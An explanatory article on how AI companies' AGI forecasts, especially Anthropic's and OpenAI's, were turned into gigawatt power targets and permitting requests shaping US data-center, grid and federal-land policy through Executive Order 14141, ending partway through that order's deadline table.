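# AI executives' AGI forecasts and United States energy, permitting and data-center policy

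## What an AGI forecast has to do with a power line

Since 2024, the leaders of American artificial intelligence companies have told the United States government that AI as capable as people, or more capable, is a few years away, and that building it in the country will take a very large amount of new electricity. They asked for faster permits, new power lines and the use of federal land. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both issued orders to advance these goals. Grid regulators and state governments followed with rules, some to speed the construction of data centers (the buildings that house AI computers) and some to slow it. By the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates were campaigning on the subject.

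The argument linking the forecast to the power line has four steps. Very capable AI is close. Building it takes ever larger data centers. Those data centers need electricity by a fixed year. Under American rules, approving buildings, power plants and power lines takes too long to supply that electricity in time, so the government must act.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, put all four steps on paper in 2025. In March Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for advice with a forecast that "powerful AI", its own term, could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In the same letter it projected that by 2027 the training of a single leading model would draw about five gigawatts, and it asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. The fourth step came in July, with Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025). A gigawatt-scale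 data center can take up to two years to build, and the builder needs nearly every permit before construction starts. A site that is to run in 2028 therefore has to clear its permits by 2026, and many of the procedures, by the company's account, take at least that long on average. (In July the company also dated both the five-gigawatt training run and the 50 gigawatts to 2028, a year later than in its letter.)

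A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Someone who doubts that human-level AI is near can still expect data centers to need a great deal of power, because ordinary use of existing AI also takes electricity. Someone who expects it next year may think that a shortage of electrical transformers is delaying construction more than permits are. How much the forecasts influenced the officials who made the policies is therefore a separate question from whether the policies make sense only if the forecasts are right.

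### AGI, "powerful AI" and forecasts

The usual name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and its definition varies even within one company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely as systems "generally smarter than humans". One could at least try to check the first definition against the jobs people do, but the second comes with no test. By April 2026 the company was emphasizing the term less, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

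Anthropic defines "powerful AI" at greater length in its letter, as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any computer interface that a person doing digital work can use, can work alone on a task for hours, days or even weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and machines through digital connections. This definition overlaps with OpenAI's, but a model that outdid every living mathematician and still could not do most office jobs would partly meet Anthropic's standard and fail OpenAI's.

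A definition becomes a forecast only when somebody attaches a date to it. OpenAI's charter gives no date; the company wrote there that the timeline "remains uncertain". Anthropic gave dates in the spring of 2025, in three statements of differing strength. It wrote in its letter that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the letter, it wrote that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the letter's introduction, it stated without qualification that powerful AI will be built "during this Administration", whose term ends in January 2029. The first claim is compatible with almost any later arrival, the second fails if nothing has appeared by the middle of 2027, and the third could still come true until the term ends. Anyone who judges the companies' record, or plans a power line around it, has to specify which claim they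 mean.

### Gigawatts, and why they have to be in one place

Companies state their needs in gigawatts of capacity, the most power a plant can produce or a site can draw at one moment. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor or the average use of some 800,000 American homes. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a study of power and permitting from the last days of the Biden administration, estimates that data centers added 2.2 gigawatts to Virginia's demand in 2023. A single five-gigawatt site would draw more than twice as much.

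Energy is capacity multiplied by time. A site that draws one gigawatt through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so 50 gigawatts of data centers at full load would use about 438 terawatt-hours. The choice of measure changes how big the request looks. Covarrubias (2025), in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, put 50 gigawatts at about 4 percent of American grid capacity. It would be nearer a tenth of annual American electricity use, because data centers run day and night and most power plants do not. Official forecasts often use energy. The Energy Department estimate that the White House cited has data centers growing from about 4.4 percent of national electricity use in 2023 to between 7 and 12 percent by 2028. Grid engineers have to build for the highest draw, so the argument over permits is mostly about gigawatts.

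Where the power must go depends on what the computers are doing. To train a model, developers feed it huge volumes of data while thousands of linked chips adjust it. Inference is running the finished model for users. Anthropic explained in July 2025 that the largest models train mainly inside single data centers, with the chips physically wired together. It expected one training run to need a two-gigawatt site in 2027 and a five-gigawatt site in 2028. If a handful of American companies did the same, training would take 20 to 25 gigawatts in a few places. Inference would take roughly as much again or more, but in smaller data centers near customers, since many uses suffer when data has to travel far. Developers can put inference sites where the local grid has room, but few places have five gigawatts to spare, so a training site of that size usually needs new power plants, new lines or both.

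It is unclear how firm that need for concentration is. The White House noted in the same assessment that some developers already trained large models across data centers in different places, and Anthropic's letter of March 2025 referred to "networked computing clusters", in the plural. If training can spread out, total demand stays the same, but the case for removing obstacles to a few giant sites is weaker.

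### Three things to build, and who approves them

An AI site may need new power plants and transmission lines as well as the data center itself, and each requires its own approvals.

For a data center on private land, the decisive permit is usually zoning approval from a town or county. The federal government has no general license for data centers and, as the White House put it, does not expressly regulate them. A project may still need approvals under the Clean Water Act or the Clean Air Act, though state agencies do much of the Clean Air Act permitting. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to lease land, grant money or issue a permit. The agency must then consider the environmental effects. It can apply a categorical exclusion, which is a finding that projects of this class need no full review, or write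 either an environmental assessment or a longer, full environmental impact statement.

A power plant needs land-use and environmental permits too, and to feed the grid, it also needs interconnection. The utility or regional grid operator studies whether the network can take the plant's output and which upgrades the owner must pay for. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, sets the framework for those studies. A plant on the data center's own site ("behind the meter") can skip the grid study but generally needs state approval.

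Connecting a very large customer also requires a study, and the division of federal and state authority over these connections is in dispute. In June 2026, FERC ordered the grid operators to address their rules for such "large loads." The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* summarizes a proposed law that would give FERC jurisdiction over the connection of any customer of 150 megawatts or more.

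States have the main authority over transmission lines. A line that crosses three states may need the consent of three utility commissions, and one of them can block a project that its neighbors want. In 2005, Congress gave FERC a limited power to approve lines itself. FERC never used it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the procedure for a revised version from 2021 was still unfinished in April 2026.

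The typical times for these approvals shown below come from the White House assessment, Anthropic's July report, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 figures, which the American Public Power Association summarized.

| Approval | What needs it | Who grants it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
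| Zoning and other land-use permits | All three projects, outside federal land | Town, county or state | Varies widely, can take years (White House, January 2025) |
| State transmission approval | Lines | Utility commission of each state on the route | Years; whole projects have averaged over 10 years since 2005 (Anthropic, July 2025) |
| Full NEPA impact statement | Any project that depends on a major federal decision with significant effects | The federal agency concerned | Median 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 (Council on Environmental Quality, January 2025) |
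| Clean Water Act permit | Sites near federal wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | 1.5 to 2 years (White House, January 2025) |
| Generator interconnection | Plants that feed the grid | Utility or grid operator, under FERC rules | Over 3 years to an agreement, over 5 to operation, in 2025 (American Public Power Association, July 2026) |

The times do not simply add up, because a developer can seek many of the approvals in parallel. Estimates also vary. The White House assessment gives an average of about four years for a full NEPA statement, while the Council on Environmental Quality, also part of the White House, published a median of 2.2 years in the same month. A few very long reviews can pull an average well above a median, and the council counts only the time from the agency's public notice to the final statement, which leaves out earlier preparation and later lawsuits. MPR News' *House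 passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a third estimate, often five years or more.

Full statements are also rare, making up about one percent of NEPA analyses, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reviewed the evidence itself and concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. This is a fair objection to the fourth step as the companies usually state it, though a multi-gigawatt site with its own power plants is more likely than most projects to need a full statement. Even so, in 2024 the Navy used only an environmental assessment for a data center and solar project at its air station in Lemoore, California, which Anthropic itself offered as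 a model.

The sources differ even more on transmission. The White House said building a new line takes four years on average, while Anthropic said a whole project takes ten years or more. Long interstate lines have the worst delays, but Anthropic mostly wanted short lines for AI sites, running several dozen miles within one state, so the ten-year figure probably overstates the delay those lines would face.

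The interconnection wait is the best documented delay, and it has begun to ease. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026. Slow paperwork is only part of the cause. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75 percent, some of it because they lacked land, buyers or financing. Permit reform would not fix shortages of equipment or workers either. When Anthropic wrote its report, American makers of transformers and circuit breakers were quoting delivery times of about three years, and electricians were scarce.

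### What a president can speed up

A president can tell federal agencies to lease land, shorten their reviews and move staff to favored projects, but cannot tell a county board to rezone a field or a state commission to approve a power line. This is why federal land is so prominent in data-center policy. A developer building on a federal site needs a NEPA review, which the executive branch can speed up, instead of state and local land-use permits. Anthropic described this as "swapping out" one set of obstacles for another. Power lines that stay on federal land also need no state approval, and older statutes let the Energy Department build a line with a private company and approve it in place of the state.

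Congress can change the division, and did so with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The law expands federal authority over certain large transmission lines and limits the length of NEPA reviews and the lawsuits against them, as Geman reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026). The times in the table all predate the law, and agencies have yet to put it into effect.

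### Who has what at stake

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic gain the most from speed. Anthropic warned in its letter that without enough domestic power, developers might have to move work abroad or postpone it. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps them with officials and investors, so the forecasts deserve scrutiny, though a company can sincerely hold a belief it profits from. Big cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own data centers and rent computing to others. They can do well whichever developer leads, but they are left with the buildings if demand disappoints.

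Utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they profit from growth, up to a point. In Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, the editor Meris Lutz writes that they are caught between the Trump administration's call to "win the AI race with China" and the duty to keep power reliable and affordable. Lutz adds that projected demand far exceeds the supply of chips, which suggests that some of the forecast data centers will never open.

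The White House can take credit for the jobs and any lead over China, but voters can also blame it for their electricity bills. The Energy Department can offer land and financing but has no say over zoning. FERC could take authority over large customers from the states, and its chairman, Laura Swett, promised "speed to power" and respect for states' rights in the same statement. Governors want the investment and tax revenue, but they also answer to customers angry about their bills, and they lose a bargaining tool whenever the federal government takes over an approval.

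Ratepayers, a utility's ordinary customers, take no direct part in most of these negotiations, and consumer advocates speak for them before the commissions. Their main fear is the stranded asset. Suppose a utility builds a power plant and a line for a one-gigawatt data center because the developer expects AGI in 2027, and the developer then cancels. The plant and line still have to be paid for, and unless a contract or rule makes the developer pay, the utility's other customers will pay through their bills for decades.

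## How companies turned model training into gigawatt targets

A utility that builds for a one-gigawatt data center is relying on somebody's estimate of what the site will draw. For a single site the calculation is short:

*site power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead*

The overhead covers everything on the site other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, network switches, cooling and electrical losses. *Estimation*, a methods note from the research group Epoch AI, splits it into a multiplier of 1.82 for the rest of the computing equipment and one of about 1.14 for the building, the 2023 average for specialized AI data centers. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rated at 700 watts each. The chips alone come to 70 megawatts, and the multipliers raise this to about 145. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric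 Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, gives the site's peak capacity as around 150 megawatts, close to the calculated figure.

The overhead varies with the equipment. For Nvidia's newer GB200 servers, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 2.44 to get the site's peak power, so the chips use about 40 percent of the electricity at peak. At that ratio, five gigawatts would run about two million chips rated at 1,000 watts each. These figures are maximums, and Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

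### How fast the largest training run grows

A company asking for power in 2028 does not yet know which chips it will buy, so forecasters work from growth rates:

*yearly growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (gain in chip efficiency × growth in run length)*

A training run with four times as much computation needs four times the power, unless the chips do more work per watt or the run lasts longer. In an EPRI example with rates close to historical ones, computation grows fourfold in a year, chips become 40 percent more efficient and runs last 26 percent longer. The power for the largest run then slightly more than doubles each year, growing by a factor of 2.27 (4 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.26).

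The largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025. The table multiplies that range by 2.27 for each later year and compares the results with the figures Anthropic gave the government.

| Year | Largest run at 2.27 times a year | Anthropic (2025), March letter | Anthropic, July report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.10–0.15 GW | | |
| 2026 | 0.2–0.3 GW | | |
| 2027 | 0.5–0.8 GW | 5 GW | 2 GW |
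| 2028 | 1.2–1.8 GW | | 5 GW |
| 2029 | 2.7–4.0 GW | | |
| 2030 | 6.0–9.0 GW | | |

EPRI's own forecast is 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 by 2030. It assumes that each year computation keeps growing about 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent and runs lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent. Under these assumptions, power grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Over five years, the higher rate leads to four times as much power demand as the lower one.

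Later data on actual buildings fit the rule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of about 2.3 a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, a factor of about 3.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives a yearly efficiency gain of a little over 40 percent. Multiplying 3.3 by the 26 percent growth in run length gives roughly fourfold growth in computation. Because the same group compiled all of these series, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, but satellite images of cooling equipment are a different kind of evidence from the published details of models.

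The forecasters rely on scaling laws to explain why computation should keep growing, since the rule cannot. Scaling laws are the finding that models improve predictably as developers put more computation into training them. EPRI expects the growth to continue in the near term but almost certainly to slow by the 2030s, since anything that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years. The three rates also affect one another. For example, a developer with more efficient chips may train a larger model instead of saving electricity.

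### The AGI date and the national grid

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early public argument connecting an AGI date to the national power supply. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024, he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He projected that the largest training cluster would need about one gigawatt around 2026, ten around 2028 and 100 around 2030, or more than a fifth of American electricity production. A tenfold rise every two years is about 3.2 times a year, faster than the top of EPRI's range.

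Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States had enough natural gas to power the clusters, but that permitting rules and climate commitments stood in the way. If Americans did not build the clusters at home, he argued, the clusters would end up in Middle Eastern dictatorships. Anthropic made most of these arguments more mildly in its March 2025 letter, including a warning about authoritarian governments that court AI companies with cheap energy.

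The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic borrowed the argument. Power forecasts without an AGI date were already circulating, including one from the research firm SemiAnalysis in March 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had planned a $100 billion campus that would open in 2028 and reach five gigawatts by 2030. *Situational Awareness* added the claim that the country's power supply could determine who built AGI first.

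### How Anthropic reached 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's July 2025 calculation starts from its figures for the power a single training run would need, two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028. The company did not publish how it derived either figure. In support, it cited an article from the law firm DLA Piper describing what leading AI companies expected, and an October 2024 report by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. According to Anthropic, those sources pointed to five gigawatts sometime between 2028 and 2030, a range in which its own date was the earliest.

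Five gigawatts in 2028 was a demanding target because power would have to grow by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 a year from its 2025 level of 100 to 150 megawatts. The March letter's date of 2027 would have required a factor of about six or seven a year, which EPRI said was much faster than the historical trend. Growth from two gigawatts in 2027 to five in 2028 would be a factor of 2.5, well within EPRI's range, so nearly all of the disagreement is about whether any training run would use two gigawatts in 2027.

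Anthropic may have had reasons that an outside forecaster could not see, since a developer knows what it has ordered. EPRI's baseline comes from published models, so it lagged the training runs then under way by at least several months. Amazon was already building a campus for Anthropic in Indiana that would eventually reach 2.2 gigawatts, though with no stated date for full capacity.

The total of 20 to 25 gigawatts for training implies that Anthropic's "handful" of American companies means four or five, all training at full size in the same period. Adding the same amount for inference gives 40 to 50 gigawatts, so "at least 50" is at or slightly above the top of that range.

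Each factor can change the total a great deal. With three companies instead of five and the same equal split, the total is 30 gigawatts. With five companies whose training runs each reach only two gigawatts in 2028, the top of EPRI's forecast, the total is 20 gigawatts.

Anthropic also reached 50 gigawatts from forecasts of AI's total power use. It took a world total of around 100 gigawatts and halved it, because the United States accounted for almost half of the world's data-center electricity. Anthropic said the country must be prepared to operate this much "to keep pace with global AI growth". The figure is therefore partly a goal, since it rests on the assumption that the United States ought to keep its share. Someone who thought a third of the world's AI computing was enough would get a lower number from the same data.

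Anthropic's wording also changed. In its March letter, it asked for 50 *additional* gigawatts dedicated to AI. By July, it was describing a total requirement of at least 50 gigawatts, which would include the data centers already running. EPRI estimated American AI capacity in 2025 at about five gigawatts, which would make the difference about a tenth of the target.

### What the outside estimates measure

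Anthropic supported its total with several published forecasts for 2028. They cover different things.

| Forecast for 2028 | What it covers | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric, 2023 | AI data centers, worldwide | 14–19 |
| SemiAnalysis, March 2024 | AI computing equipment without cooling | About 80 worldwide, 56 of them in the US |
| RAND, 2025 | AI, worldwide, projected from chip production | 117 |
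| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | All US data centers, for AI and other uses | 74–132 |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | AI in the US | At least 50 |

SemiAnalysis counted only computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a whole facility's power by multiplying the equipment's power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Those multipliers would turn 56 gigawatts into 67 to 78. The research organization RAND extrapolated from chip production, so its estimate reflects what factories could supply, whether or not customers would buy it all. Half of RAND's world total is about 58 gigawatts. Berkeley Lab's range includes data centers that handle email, banking and video, though Anthropic expected AI to account for most of the load.

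After these adjustments, "at least 50" looks cautious compared with the sources Anthropic chose, but less so compared with EPRI's forecast that American AI capacity would pass 50 gigawatts by 2030, two years after Anthropic's date. EPRI estimated 60 gigawatts for 2030 by extending the recent growth in installed chips, 70 from chip production and 50 from the 2025 growth in technology companies' investment. Using Bloomberg Intelligence's more modest forecast of that investment, it estimated 30.

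How fast U.S. capacity would have to grow to reach 50 gigawatts depended on the starting point, which nobody knew well. EPRI assumed that AI data centers had 10 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. Going from five gigawatts to 50 in three years would mean more than doubling every year. But according to Epoch AI, the world total was about 30 gigawatts by the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was American, growth of about 50 percent a year would be enough to reach 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. This better count of existing chips made the national total much more plausible, but it didn't make the five-gigawatt training run any more so.

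A further problem is that Berkeley Lab mainly forecasts energy, and readers convert it to capacity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated the laboratory's forecast and expected data centers to use 464 terawatt-hours in 2028. Spread evenly over the year, that is 53 gigawatts. But data centers request grid connections well above their average draw to allow for backup systems and maintenance, and the update estimates that they use around 50 percent of that capacity. On this basis, 53 gigawatts of average use becomes 106 gigawatts of connections. If sites used 80 percent of their connections, it would be 66 gigawatts. Officials who see these figures without the assumptions behind them could plan for twice as much grid capacity as others using the same forecast.

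The update also shows two factors in the site formula moving in opposite directions. Since the laboratory's 2024 edition, analysts had cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, yet the electricity estimate for 2028 stayed in the middle of the earlier range. The market was moving toward fewer, more powerful chips.

### Counting back from 2028

Allowing two years for construction, Anthropic then worked backward from 2028 to its 2026 deadline for permits. An appendix to the July report turns this into a calendar for projects on federal land:

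- From July to December 2025, the government selects Energy and Defense Department sites, invites proposals and chooses developers.
- By June 2026, agencies finish a general environmental review of data centers, which they can begin before choosing any site, along with whatever review each site still needs.
- From July 2026 to January 2028, developers build solar plants on nearby federal land.
- By early 2028, the data centers themselves are complete.

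Anthropic called these dates notional targets, not forecasts. They leave less than a year for environmental review, although the median full environmental impact statement finished in 2024 had taken 2.2 years. They also assume that the government adopts Anthropic's proposals and that equipment shortages cause no significant delay. American-made transformers usually took three years to arrive at the time, so a developer who ordered one in July 2025 would have received it in mid-2028, after the building was supposed to be running.

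Construction can start before a grid connection is approved, because the utility can continue its study while builders work. Anthropic wanted approval to take two to three years instead of four to six. It saw little prospect of avoiding the grid altogether, since even the largest American nuclear plants produce only 4 to 4.5 gigawatts and nobody could build new ones by 2028.

Epoch AI (2025) confirmed the two-year construction time, finding that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. It used satellite images, permits and company statements to measure the time from the start of construction, so the finding doesn't include how long developers waited for approval beforehand.

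### Where the AGI forecast enters

Neither the two formulas nor the steps from two gigawatts to 50 include a date for AGI. Someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away could accept the whole calculation if they expect computation to keep growing and rival companies to keep paying for it.

The forecast does not fit the power figures very well. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, the earliest dates in Anthropic's letter, developers would have built it on smaller sites, before the five-gigawatt ones opened in 2028. They would then use the new power to run those systems for millions of users and to train their successors. That may be a good reason to build the larger sites, and Anthropic did argue that the benefits of AI depend on wide use, but it is different from needing the power to reach powerful AI.

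The forecast mainly supplies a deadline and a sense of the stakes. In the letter, Anthropic compared powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If data centers will house AI like that, a government has reason to care which country they are built in, and a two-year delay looks like a national loss. Without the forecast, the same delay is mostly a problem for the company and its investors.

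Delays in opening a data center can be a serious problem for AI companies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. A company should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of electricity to open a year sooner. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect AI to transform the world, but their estimate doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so a developer of ordinary chatbots would press for fast permits too. The case for having the public bear costs to save the developer that money, however, rests mostly on the AGI forecast.

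Urgency directly raises power demand in one way, by favoring shorter training runs. Recent large runs have lasted about 100 days. A run that uses five gigawatts for 100 days could do the same computation with 1.25 gigawatts over 400 days, using the same kind of chips. Developers avoid such long runs because chips and methods improve quickly. EPRI cites an analysis which found that any run longer than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later on better equipment. Competitors release new models every few months, which pushes developers toward even shorter runs. EPRI's forecast exceeds the historical trend mainly because it assumes that run lengths will grow more slowly than they have so far. A developer who believes that AGI is close, and that coming second would be a disaster, has a strong reason to choose a shorter run at a larger site.

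### Weak links in the calculation

Developers may not need five gigawatts in one place. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, according to EPRI, and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI described a ten-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. All the sites must keep updating a single shared model, which requires a great deal of fiber-optic cable and reduces efficiency somewhat. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Splitting the work would leave the total power demand unchanged. A dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, and a developer would face a dozen local zoning boards instead of one. Still, it would remove much of the reason for giving a few giant projects special treatment, because many more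 places can supply 800 megawatts than five gigawatts.

Better algorithms could reduce the need for computation. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same result with about a third as much computation each year. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention in early 2025 with models that took about a tenth of the computation of comparable American ones. The forecasters reply that computation grew more than fourfold a year through a decade of similar gains, because developers used the savings to train more capable models. After DeepSeek's release, the largest American cloud companies all announced big increases in AI investment for 2025. The forecasters' account of what companies do seems right to me as far as the record goes, but it implies that the gigawatts are for making models more capable rather than for matching existing ones.

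If the rate of improvement held, a model that needed five gigawatts in 2028 would need less than 200 megawatts in 2031, even on the same chips. Giant sites are necessary to reach a given level of ability first, but a country willing to wait three years could reach it with far less power.

Inference may also outgrow training. Published figures on the split between them are old and differ widely. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for 2024 was $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Facebook reported in 2022 that 70 percent of its AI power capacity went to inference and 20 percent to training. If training is half of the total, as at OpenAI, 20 to 25 gigawatts for training implies 40 to 50 overall, close to Anthropic's figure. Facebook's split implies 100 to 125. EPRI mentions a theoretical argument that training and inference should stay roughly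 equal, because better training makes each use of a model more valuable, but it treats the future split as unknown.

Growth in inference would thus support a large national total while weakening the case for giant sites. It might also strain the grid less. Anthropic stressed that inference should be close to customers, but an Energy Department report quoted by EPRI found that operators can move many requests to wherever power is available, with little harm to users when speed is not critical.

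The demand may be partly self-fulfilling. Anthropic supported its five-gigawatt figure with the expectations of leading AI companies. EPRI supported its trend with a list of company plans, which included Anthropic's own five-gigawatt prediction, though EPRI noted that no concrete project was behind it. A utility that finds the same number in several documents may therefore be seeing one industry's opinion repeated. Companies also build larger sites than they need so that they can keep their options open. EPRI observes that Amazon could use the Indiana campus for smaller models or inference if training runs on that scale prove unnecessary.

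Companies' spending and customer growth, the usual defense of gigawatt targets, are good evidence that people want AI computing but weaker evidence that any model needs five gigawatts to train on. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). But chips are too expensive to leave idle, so a site built for training will fill up with other work whether or not a model needs all of its power. Some suppliers have also doubted that demand will last. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed federal loan guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, who were wary of expanding in case AI's demand for power weakened.

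Fifty gigawatts of data centers would not necessarily require 50 gigawatts of new power plants, although the March letter asked for that much. The grid has spare capacity except at peak demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that it could accommodate 76 gigawatts of data centers if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at those times, but adds that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. Anthropic suggested a version of this idea to utilities, which could offer faster connections to customers who agree to use less electricity on peak days.

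## September 2024 to January 2025: Biden's federal land order and the Stargate launch

On September 12, 2024, six months before Anthropic sent its letter, Biden's senior staff met executives from AI and power companies at the White House to discuss electricity and permits for large data centers. The White House (2024) listed twelve industry guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the heads of two power companies, AES and Exelon. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, attended with the secretaries of energy and commerce. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, and Ben Della Rocca of the National Security Council staff also attended, and both later talked publicly about the administration's reasoning.

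The administration announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure that day to coordinate the agencies. Its other promises were modest. The Permitting Council, a federal body that keeps reviews of big projects on schedule, would draw up timetables with developers. The Energy Department would help developers reuse closed coal plants, which already have grid connections, and the Army Corps of Engineers would identify which of its existing general permits data centers could use. The big cloud companies repeated their pledges to reach net zero carbon emissions.

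Nobody on the guest list represented electricity customers or state regulators. One critic quoted by FedScoop (2024) expected utilities to profit while the public paid more for energy. On October 4, advocacy groups wrote to Biden with concerns about the meeting (National Consumer Law Center, 2024). The task force held a broader meeting on October 29 that included grid operators and nonprofit groups, and the White House (2024) said that AI data centers should run on clean energy without raising Americans' costs. The September announcement had already mentioned low energy costs, so that wording can't be credited mainly to the critics. Both conditions went into the order Biden signed in January.

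### OpenAI's five-gigawatt pitch

After the September meeting, OpenAI gave officials a paper on the benefits of five-gigawatt data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024). The paper, OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), describes a single campus with two million AI chips, 30 million square feet of space and a cost of $100 billion. The chip count matches the site formula's result for five gigawatts. To explain the need for such a campus, OpenAI cited only "computational demand trends for frontier AI models" and gave no figures.

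OpenAI's main arguments were jobs and rivalry with China. It estimated that a five-gigawatt campus in Texas would support about 48,000 jobs once it was running, only 4,000 of them at the data center. OpenAI derived the rest from an economic model of spending by the site and its workers, based on the company's own estimate that the site would earn $40 billion a year. It also warned that any investment America failed to attract would go to Chinese projects.

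*OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of these campuses. Seven would draw 35 gigawatts. Dominguez did not believe the five-gigawatt proposal was feasible, and certainly not in time to matter for national security. He had a commercial interest in saying otherwise, since Constellation had just agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft from 2028. Running one of OpenAI's campuses would take six reactors of that size. A source at OpenAI called the five-gigawatt figure "illustrative", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*.

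OpenAI (2024) also filed comments with the Commerce Department on November 4, the day before the presidential election, titled *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*. The company expected North America to add about 200 gigawatts to its grid by 2030 and wrote that advanced AI models might require 100 of them. It supported NEPA's goals but complained about the combined burden of federal rules. It noted that natural gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, while transmission lines can take ten or more.

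On November 13, eight days after Trump won the election, OpenAI (2024) published a blueprint with five proposals:

- AI Economic Zones, where states would receive incentives to approve data centers and power plants faster.
- A National Transmission Highway Act, with new money and legal authority for power lines, fiber-optic cable and gas pipelines.
- Government "backstops" for expensive energy projects, such as a commitment to buy the power.
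- A compact with other countries in the Western Hemisphere on capital, supply chains and skilled workers.
- Use of the Navy's experience with about 100 small submarine reactors to help revive civilian nuclear construction.

The third proposal, a federal promise to buy the electricity, would shift the most risk to taxpayers. The promise lets a developer borrow cheaply to build a power plant, but if the data center never opens, taxpayers bear the loss on the plant.

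On the day of the blueprint, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The host hoped for a partnership with OpenAI to analyze AI's energy needs (transcript, CSIS, *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI*, 2024). Such partnerships can be useful because the company has data that nobody else has, but they also make it harder for officials to find an estimate independent of the industry.

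None of OpenAI's three papers mentions AGI. Altman had written in his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. OpenAI quoted the essay in its blueprint, on the need for "compute, energy, and human will", but left out the forecast. In writing, at least, the company asked for power on grounds that an official with no opinion about AGI could accept.

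### Executive Order 14141

Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order set a tight schedule and directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease land to companies that would build, at their own expense, AI data centers and the power plants to run them.

| Deadline | Step |
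|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three suitable sites, "if possible" |
| March 15, 2025 | The Interior Department identifies federal land for clean power plants to serve them |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy invite proposals, which companies have up to 30 days to submit |
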